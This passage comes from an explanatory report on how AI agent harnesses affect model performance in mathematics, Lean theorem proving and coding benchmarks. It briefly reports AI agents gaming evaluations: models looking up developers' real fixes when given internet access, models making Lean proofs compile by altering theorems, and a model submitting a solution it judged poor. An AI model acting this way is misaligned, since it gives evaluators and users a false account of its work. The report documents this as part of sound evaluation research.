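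Since September, the foundation has published both scores with separate labels, but news coverage sometimes mixes them. The Next Web admits that its launch story compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

Harnesses from outside the AI companies are harder to judge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts them if they are general-purpose and reproducible, and lists one called Tycho at 100% for $2,986. But for ARC-AGI-3, developers report their own scores on the public games. ARC Prize verifies an entry only if its code is open and its score on semi-private games, which its developers have never seen, is within 15 points of its public score.

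## Harness gains in mathematics

Harnesses suit mathematics because a reader can judge a proof from its text alone. A critic can check it line by line, identify the step that fails and ask for a repair, without running an experiment or waiting for hidden tests. Checking a proof is also usually easier than finding one, so a model that rarely writes a correct proof may still recognise one. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step. Sampling many attempts and selecting one therefore tends to work better in mathematics than in most fields.

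In July 2025, Huang and Yang applied this approach to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must give full proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a harness built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and later used with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers did not train the models or give them web search, code or other tools.

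### The verification-and-refinement pipeline

The harness uses the same model as solver and verifier, with a different prompt for each role:

1. Draft. The solver writes a rigorous proof. If it can't find a complete one, the prompt tells it to present only partial results that it can prove.
2. Self-improve. The solver reviews its draft and continues working on it.
3. Verify. The verifier checks each step like an olympiad grader, without fixing anything, and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
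4. Review the report (optional). The model deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. Correct. The solver revises the proof using the report, and the harness returns to step 3.
6. Accept or reject. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after repeated corrections.

Step 2 is mainly a way around a length limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of private reasoning per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Huang and Yang consider this too few for a typical olympiad problem, and the first drafts they looked at were mostly poor. A second call gives the model up to another 32,768 tokens.

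The five checks in step 6 make the harness much stricter. Suppose the verifier passes a flawed proof 30% of the time and a correct one 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, a flawed proof passes all five checks 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) and a correct one 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Losing some correct proofs is acceptable, since the harness can try again. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when a model checks its own work, because it may overlook the same mistake every time. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes objects to gaps that a mathematician would ignore.

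### Scores against a simpler test

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. For a baseline, Huang and Yang used results from MathArena, which tests models on new contest problems before developers can train on them. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best one itself in a knockout tournament. Two human judges then graded the winner. The table gives the average points over four such runs.

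| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Pipeline, with each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | solved |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | solved |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | solved |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 | solved |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | solved |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not solved |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 | about 35 |

Two of the published percentages don't match these figures. Huang and Yang quote 21.4% for Grok 4 from MathArena's website, which is nine points instead of five. They also report their own result as 85.7%, or 36 points, though five complete solutions are worth 35. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison much.

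The baseline already includes a simple harness that chooses among 32 proofs. One of MathArena's judges looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores without selection would have been below 10%. The table therefore compares two harnesses, and the gap between a single attempt and the pipeline is probably larger than the gap in the table.

The most striking gain was on Problem 2, which the pipeline solved with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the two models scored nothing in four runs, with 32 proofs to choose from each time. Either they wrote no sound proof or they failed to recognise one. Criticism and repair weren't enough for any model to solve Problem 6. Gemini found an easy upper bound, then used a false claim about how the puzzle's tiles could be placed to argue that nothing smaller was possible.

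The budgets are hard to compare because Huang and Yang give no total cost. MathArena's method takes 32 drafts and 31 comparisons per answer, and a full set of six answers cost $54 with GPT-5, $108 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $132 with Grok 4. Huang and Yang's pipeline can succeed in as few as seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), but they restarted it an unstated number of times per problem, and each restart could include many rounds of correction. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computing, which the definition of a scaffolding overhang excludes.

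In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang also gave the model hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got solutions to both problems with more computation. They conclude that the hints only reduced the computation needed. That seems right about what the model can do, but in the runs with hints a person had chosen a suitable method for each problem, so only the later solutions count as gains from the harness itself.

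### The same pipeline on other problems

MathArena ran a fairer test of Huang and Yang's public code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The contest took place after the code came out, so nobody could have tuned the harness to its problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the harness, which would have placed it 92nd and third among 434 human contestants.

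The gain was much smaller on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems graded by experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the basic problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced ones. The advanced problems come from three sources, with gains of about 2, 12 and 19 points. Repeated restarts may explain part of the larger gain on the 2025 olympiad, but they can't explain the gain on the university contest, where MathArena ran the code itself. The harness added 37 points on one contest but 7 on the advanced ProofBench problems, which suggests that no single figure describes its effect.

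*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a later harness that more than doubled the pipeline's score on the advanced problems with the same model and about a tenth of the budget. If its baseline is the published 24.8%, the new score is at least about 50%. Because this gain came with a smaller budget, it is better evidence of a scaffolding overhang than the original olympiad result.

### Lean as feedback

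Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is code that compiles only if every step follows from the previous ones. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message that shows where. An author can also mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and Lean can then report what remains to be proved there. A harness can pass both kinds of message to the model, giving it far more precise feedback than a language model acting as verifier would.

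Lean also almost never accepts a wrong proof, so checker errors don't limit the gains from repeated sampling. A harness could in principle keep sampling until a proof compiled, but this is useless in practice if the model almost never writes a complete proof in one attempt.

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured what feedback adds. They used PutnamBench, which consists of problems from an undergraduate contest translated into Lean. On 100 of these problems, every model they tried proved only about 5% when it had 20 independent attempts. They then built up a harness one part at a time with Claude Opus 4.5:

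- Feedback gave the largest gain. The model saw its last attempt and Lean's error messages, and tried again.
- Memory gave the second largest. After each attempt, the model updated a short set of notes on what it had learned. This worked better than showing it the last five attempts in full, and cost 20% less.
- Search tools for Lean's mathematical library and the web added a smaller amount.

The complete harness, with more reasoning per call and up to 50 rounds, proved 54.7% of all PutnamBench problems. The 5% and 54.7% figures come from different problem sets and budgets, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the gain. However, Requena and colleagues also compared repair with starting afresh at equal numbers of attempted proofs, and repair still did far better.

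In single attempts without the harness, all the models did about equally badly, but with it the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. The Gemini models often tried to import files from older versions of Lean. This mistake caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models.

Another experiment isolates the benefit of dividing a proof into parts. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses Lean to prove or disprove that a compiler's optimised code still does what the original code did. Its harness guides the model through a series of smaller goals. On code without loops, the model proved all 60 correct optimisations and disproved all 60 incorrect ones with this guidance. When it had to write each proof from scratch, with all other settings the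 same, it proved 47 and disproved 49. On code with loops, the harness made little difference, perhaps because there were only 28 cases and the model could handle 25 of them without guidance.

The choice of model still matters with a good harness. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that a harness without any special training matched the best published open-source result on a Lean benchmark. Its developers also tried smaller models on four problems. Claude Sonnet proved all four, and the still smaller Haiku proved only the two short ones. Requena and colleagues likewise found that stronger models gained more from the same harness. In Fan and colleagues' coding tests, by contrast, stronger models did not gain more from written plans.

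Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A model can also make a proof compile by altering the theorem or using a programming trick, so Requena and colleagues' harness has a second model check for this. For a well-known open problem, people who understand the subject still need to read the formal statement.

### An open problem and an unreleased model

In November 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which dates from the late 2000s. The theorem implies that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, an ordinary computer can answer it for most such strings without reading exponentially more bits.

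The conjecture is about polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in the value when that variable flips. If v is the variance of the value over random inputs, the conjecture states that some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the polynomial is nearly constant.

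PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that its research system, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The system improved the result twice while working on related problems, and Lean accepted both the original proof and the final version. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), adds that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the formal proof and the first draft of the paper, which the system's developer, David Turturean, then reviewed. Four specialists who had settled a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter exposition of it.

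PSI has not reported running the same model without its system. Aaronson (2026), who co-formulated the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he does not know what role the harness played compared with the model. The proof therefore shows what the model and harness can do together, but not how much the harness added. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of proofs that OpenAI had published in October, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. Even if he is right, OpenAI used a different model, so its attempt can't show what PSI's model would do without the harness.

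A useful comparison would run the same model for three days with the same computing power in a minimal Lean loop like the one Requena and colleagues built. If the minimal loop also produced a proof, the model would account for most of the result. The model had no public release, so only someone with access to it could run this test, and there is no release-day score from which to measure an overhang.

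A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got the best result on a test of ten math problems, solving six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The system is built around a ChatGPT model that can consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck. Comparing the system with ChatGPT alone would not isolate the effect of the harness, because the council also adds the abilities of other models.

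### Newly trained models

The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from AI companies using their own models. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) lists several from November alone, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs by both Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem), and OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. These companies control both the weights and the harness, and readers can't tell from the proofs alone how much each contributed.

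The 2025 olympiad allows a closer comparison between new training and a new harness. OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 points with a new model, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google's model was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, as Huang and Yang's pipeline did. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that models already on the market had much of the ability needed for such problems, and that Deep Think merely realised this potential. Huang and Yang's result supports that view, since their pipeline solved as many problems with an older public model. But the olympiad has only six problems, and on the basic problems of IMO-ProofBench, Google's new model scored 89.0%, about 20 percentage points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pipeline.

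## Controlled comparisons of harnesses on the same model

Most of the gains described so far come from reports by the people who built the harness. People seldom publish results for a harness that adds nothing, so these reports probably overstate the usual gain. Controlled comparisons of several harnesses reduce this bias, because the researchers report the scores whichever harness wins. Such studies mostly find differences of a few points, but some find 20 or more.

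### Further training and harness work on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an early comparison of this kind to find out how much an agent could improve after a safety evaluation, through either further training by the developer or a better harness. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions with web access. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had stopped rising by that point.

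METR's simplest harness had only a command line and Python. In it, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5% (± 2) and the June 2023 version scored 30% (± 6), so OpenAI's further training added 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then kept the June version fixed and changed only the harness. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among the eight. Together, these changes raised the score by 8 points to 38% (± 6), a gain that was not statistically significant.

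These are probably the results behind Aschenbrenner's report that GPT-4 rose from 20% to nearly 40% on METR's tasks. If so, harness work accounts for only about eight points of that rise, and even that gain required some training, because METR had to train the model that rated the actions.

Both figures could be inaccurate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so some of the 26 points may reflect poor prompting. It also left out obvious ways to improve the agent, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and expected that the agent could still get a good deal better.

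Two public harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. One was AutoGPT, which had inspired much of the early writing about overhangs. The other was the LangChain software library's version of ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting. It did very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hung. METR found it much easier to make the agent worse than to make it much better.

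### Coding products and plain harnesses

Companies have since put far more work into their harnesses, so the 2024 result might be out of date. In February 2026 METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

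METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which one model call suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. To see how far the results depended on chance, METR resampled them at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction, but they show no sign of a large advantage for the commercial products, Claude Code and Codex.

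A plausible explanation for this is that companies build these products for people who check on the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks involve no human input. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens seems a less likely explanation, because the time horizon barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

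METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better in Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter.

### A 28-point gap on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on GAIA, the set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, and gave five models three attempts at each question in each of three harnesses:

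- ReAct.
- Planner-actor-rater. A planner divides up the question, an actor uses the tools, and a rater reviews the work and can send it back.
- Planner-then-executor. The model writes a full plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh context.

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that Anthropic's own client software could not read. These crashes were the main reason Starace completed only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. They mostly affected the two harnesses with a planner, so the size of the gap depends on how one counts the crashed runs.

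| Model | Best minus worst harness on Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong (points) | Same, crashed runs left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus is right only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. They might have succeeded less often, because they crashed when the model tried to fetch web pages, and questions that require this may be harder than average. If every crashed run would have failed, the gap is 14 points.

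The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 compared with ReAct, and planner-then-executor multiplied them by about 3.6. Two different designs with the same tools gave almost the same gain, which suggests that much of it came from the tools or from having any written plan. The clearest effect of design alone was to lower Haiku's score on Level 1, which was only 22.6% in planner-then-executor, well below its score in planner-actor-rater with the same tools.

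To save money, Starace also switched off reasoning for every model. A harness that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps between harnesses could be smaller when reasoning is on.

### What changes when nothing changes

Most comparisons use a single run per harness, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from luck. Liu and Han (2026) addressed this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by also rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode is an open-source product with many tools, and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

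The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the developers' real fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

In the median comparison, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was best overall. Each had the top score on two of the seven models, with a tie on the remaining one, and their averages were within 1.5 points of one another.

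Four of the models also ran on the other 447 tasks. Where the table gives two scores, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |

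Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The DeepSeek row shows how a single run can mislead. The three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode in the second. That difference was statistically significant and, without the first run, could have been mistaken for an effect of the harness. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

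A few differences between harnesses were too large to dismiss as noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits this limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so a harness that does badly with one model can do well with another.

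The test may understate differences between harnesses for the strongest model. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved 458 of the 492 tasks in the two sets, or 93%. If OpenAI is right about how many Verified tasks have serious flaws, a model that had never seen the answers should struggle to pass 84%. Opus 5.5 may therefore remember some of the fixes, and tasks it solves from memory can't show whether one harness is better. The other benchmarks in the study reduce this concern. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within two points of each other on spreadsheet editing, and on data analysis Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

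### A five-point difference on 80 tasks

Liu and Han's 13% makes it possible to estimate how often luck alone produces a given difference. Suppose that two harnesses are equally good and that each runs once on 80 tasks. They will have different outcomes on about 10 of the tasks, and each of the 10 is equally likely to favour either harness. A difference of five points is four tasks, which takes a split of at least 7 to 3. The chance of such a split is

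2 × [C(10,7) + C(10,8) + C(10,9) + C(10,10)] / 2¹⁰ = 352 / 1,024 ≈ 34%

So two equally good harnesses will differ by five points or more about a third of the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a result would need a split of at least 9 to 1, a difference of 10 points.

If two equally good harnesses have different outcomes on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). With d at 13%, that is 4.0 points on 80 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 445 tasks detects a true difference of five points about four times in five, and that a test on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference about half the time.

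*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with deepagents, a harness that works with models from any company, on 80 tasks with two runs of each. Most of the tasks came from the private code of Arjmandi's company, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to have affected the results.

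| Model | Vendor's harness (%) | Neutral harness (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither vendor's harness had a detectable advantage on average, but the intervals are wide enough to include differences that would matter in practice. The sample also overrepresented tasks on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in an earlier test. Arjmandi included all 24 of these tasks, and they made up 30% of the final set compared with 9% of the full collection.

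The average for Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from the company's code and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. A difference this large between the two types of task would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and with only 19 contest problems, the lead on them could be from 3 to 45 points.

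The result for Opus also depends on how unfinished runs are scored. Each run had a 20-minute limit, which Opus reached in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness and once with Anthropic's. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished runs passed. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, as an early design document proposed, the neutral harness would have scored about 43%, and Anthropic's would have been nearly six percentage points ahead.

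### Similar scores at different costs

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in score. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that a run in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference well within random variation. In *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, Dickson (2026) reported a maximum cost difference of threefold from an earlier version of the study with five models. On the same 45 hardest tasks, the other models with a list price showed smaller cost differences, from 8% with Claude Opus 5.5 to about twofold with HY4-Preview.

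Part of a harness's token use comes from the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every model call. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that sends fewer tokens per call can still use more in total if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness.

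Other comparisons found similar or larger differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, a vendor's test of 22 harnesses with five models, found that the choice of harness could change the cost of a task by a factor of 1.8 with one model and 5 with another. The best-value harness was different for every model.

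Cost is also easy to get wrong. Arjmandi withdrew the cost figures in the first version of the study because the software had counted some of the neutral harness's tokens twice. In the corrected figures, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's, but many runs left no usage record, and Arjmandi considers it unresolved which harness cost more.

These differences matter for the overhang because its definition fixes the token budget. If a harness gets the same score with a third of the tokens, the same budget allows three attempts instead of one. The score then goes up if there is a good way to choose among them.

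### Whether stronger models gain less

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The three Claude models fit this prediction on Level 1, where, excluding crashed runs, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of the three.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between types of task. It tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of issues from software projects, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode made little difference to the weakest, helped those in the middle, and scored almost the same as mini-SWE-agent with the strongest (34.3% and 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that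 very weak models can't make use of a complex harness and very strong ones don't need it.

The decline for Qwen is weak evidence on its own. If outcomes in the two harnesses differed on 13% of tasks, each lead would have a standard error of about two points, and the drop from 6.0 to 2.7 would be only about as large as its own standard error. But the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows a similar decline. OpenHands, a more elaborate harness, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

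Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program and has to write new source code that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200, the strongest Qwen model scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code, and the strongest DeepSeek model scored 7 to 8 points higher in either product than in mini-SWE-agent. On a third benchmark, with 54 varied tasks that involve existing software projects, only the stronger models did better in OpenCode.

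To find out what caused the gain on ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Specialised helper agents added 5.9 and 4.5 points. These agents study the original program, compare its behaviour with the new version's and review the result. General-purpose helpers and context compression both lowered the scores. With every feature switched on, the scores rose by 7.4 and 6.2 points, which was most of the commercial products' lead.

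Records of individual runs suggest that the better harness helped because even a strong model can be poor at judging how long to explore before it starts writing. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen ran one program 133 times to study its behaviour and then passed only 25% of the tests. In the harness with the full set of features, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. Qwen ran another program only three times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 75% after 45 runs in the fuller harness.

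A commentator's analysis of a test by Ramp, a business-software company, gives some support to the idea that stronger models gain less from better harnesses on coding tasks. Ramp tested models in their own vendors' harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) compared each model's change in score in the generic harness with its score on a general intelligence index. GPT-6 Luna, a weak model by this index, lost 9.8 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

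With only 13 models, the trend falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the index explains about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Training may explain some of the remaining variation. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, so a large loss may mean that a model was trained on its vendor's tools.

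### Repairing a harness and refining one

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they start from harnesses of very different quality. Large gains mostly come from repairing a harness that prevents the model from working properly. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% on coding tasks with only a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *Same Model, Different Harness* reports on a model with a context window of only 20,480 tokens, which a coding task quickly fills. Shortening old tool results and interrupting repeated or stalled work raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness had a similar fault, because it deleted the model's reasoning after every move.

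Refining a harness that already works usually adds little. Liu and Han cite another study in which, with the model held fixed, 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. In their own tests, Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of the 45 hardest tasks when they removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line, or used a year-old release.

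This explanation could become circular, since any harness looks defective once someone has built a better one. But many faults are visible in the logs, such as cut-off responses, calls to tools that don't exist, or runs that end because the context is full. Even these faults don't always hurt performance much. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window in 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent, but it also failed most of the same tasks in the other two harnesses.

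Whether a harness is good enough also depends on the length of the task. A bare command line is enough to fix a bug in a few files, which is why mini-SWE-agent does so well on SWE-bench. Rebuilding a whole program gives the model many more chances to lose track of a requirement or stop testing too soon, and mini-SWE-agent scored 7 to 9 points below the commercial products on that task. The value of context compression depends on how much room the model has for context. Compression helped Fan and colleagues' models mainly when the window was small. Hu and colleagues gave their models far more room, so compression had fewer overflows to prevent and could still remove details that the model needed later.

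Access to tools and reasoning can also widen the gaps between harnesses, as it may have done in Starace's study. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two harnesses. The drop amounts to only five tasks, so it could be chance, but the pattern is consistent with a fuller harness making up for some missing reasoning.

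Most of these comparisons also measure something narrower than a scaffolding overhang, which depends on the best harness anyone has tried. Liu and Han, Arjmandi, and METR in 2026 compared a few general-purpose harnesses. Even if Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent get the same score, a harness built for a particular kind of task might beat both. METR's work in 2024 and Hu and colleagues' modified harness come closer to measuring the overhang, because the researchers were trying to raise a frozen model's score. They gained 6 to 8 points after trying only a handful of designs.

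## More reliable or more capable: what kind of gain a harness gives

Two harnesses can raise a model's score by the same amount but have different effects on what it can do. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks half the time and never solves the others, so it scores 20%. A harness that makes it solve the same 40 tasks every time doubles the score to 40%. So does a harness that lets it solve 80 tasks half the time. But if the model gets many attempts at each task, it solves the same 40 tasks with the first harness as it did without it, and 80 with the second.

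These harnesses have the same pass@1 but differ in coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts. Only higher coverage expands what people can make a released model do, because anyone able to recognise a correct answer could have solved the original 40 tasks by running the old harness repeatedly.

Reliability still matters when nobody can check the answers, or when a failed attempt prevents another try. Higher reliability can also increase coverage on long tasks, because errors compound. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing 50 steps without error from 0.5% to 61%.

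Coverage also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that fails a task 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so a task can be called "out of reach" only for a given number of attempts.

### Optimised harnesses against larger models

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) measured both quantities before and after optimising a harness. They used an automated method from *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and run records of all earlier harnesses, looks for the causes of failures and writes new versions. Their agent, Claude Opus 5, could propose up to 40 harnesses in each optimisation. Kim and colleagues chose one harness using validation tasks and ran it many times on separate test tasks.

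The models that did the tasks were much weaker than Opus 5, and their weights stayed frozen. For comparison, the researchers ran the original harness with either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning.

Three of the tests were classification problems: diagnosing a disease from symptoms, predicting the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), and predicting which chemicals went into a reaction (USPTO). The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the larger model was GPT-OSS-120B.

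| Test | Attempts | 20B, original harness (%) | 20B, optimised harness (%) | 120B, original harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Diagnosis | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model in the optimised harness led the large one by 16 points with one attempt. It had fallen behind by the eleventh attempt and trailed by 4 points after 64. Most of the small model's improvement was in reliability. Of its 25-point gain over the original harness, 21 points came from 49 cases that it had already solved at least once. It also solved seven new cases, but no longer solved four that it had solved before.

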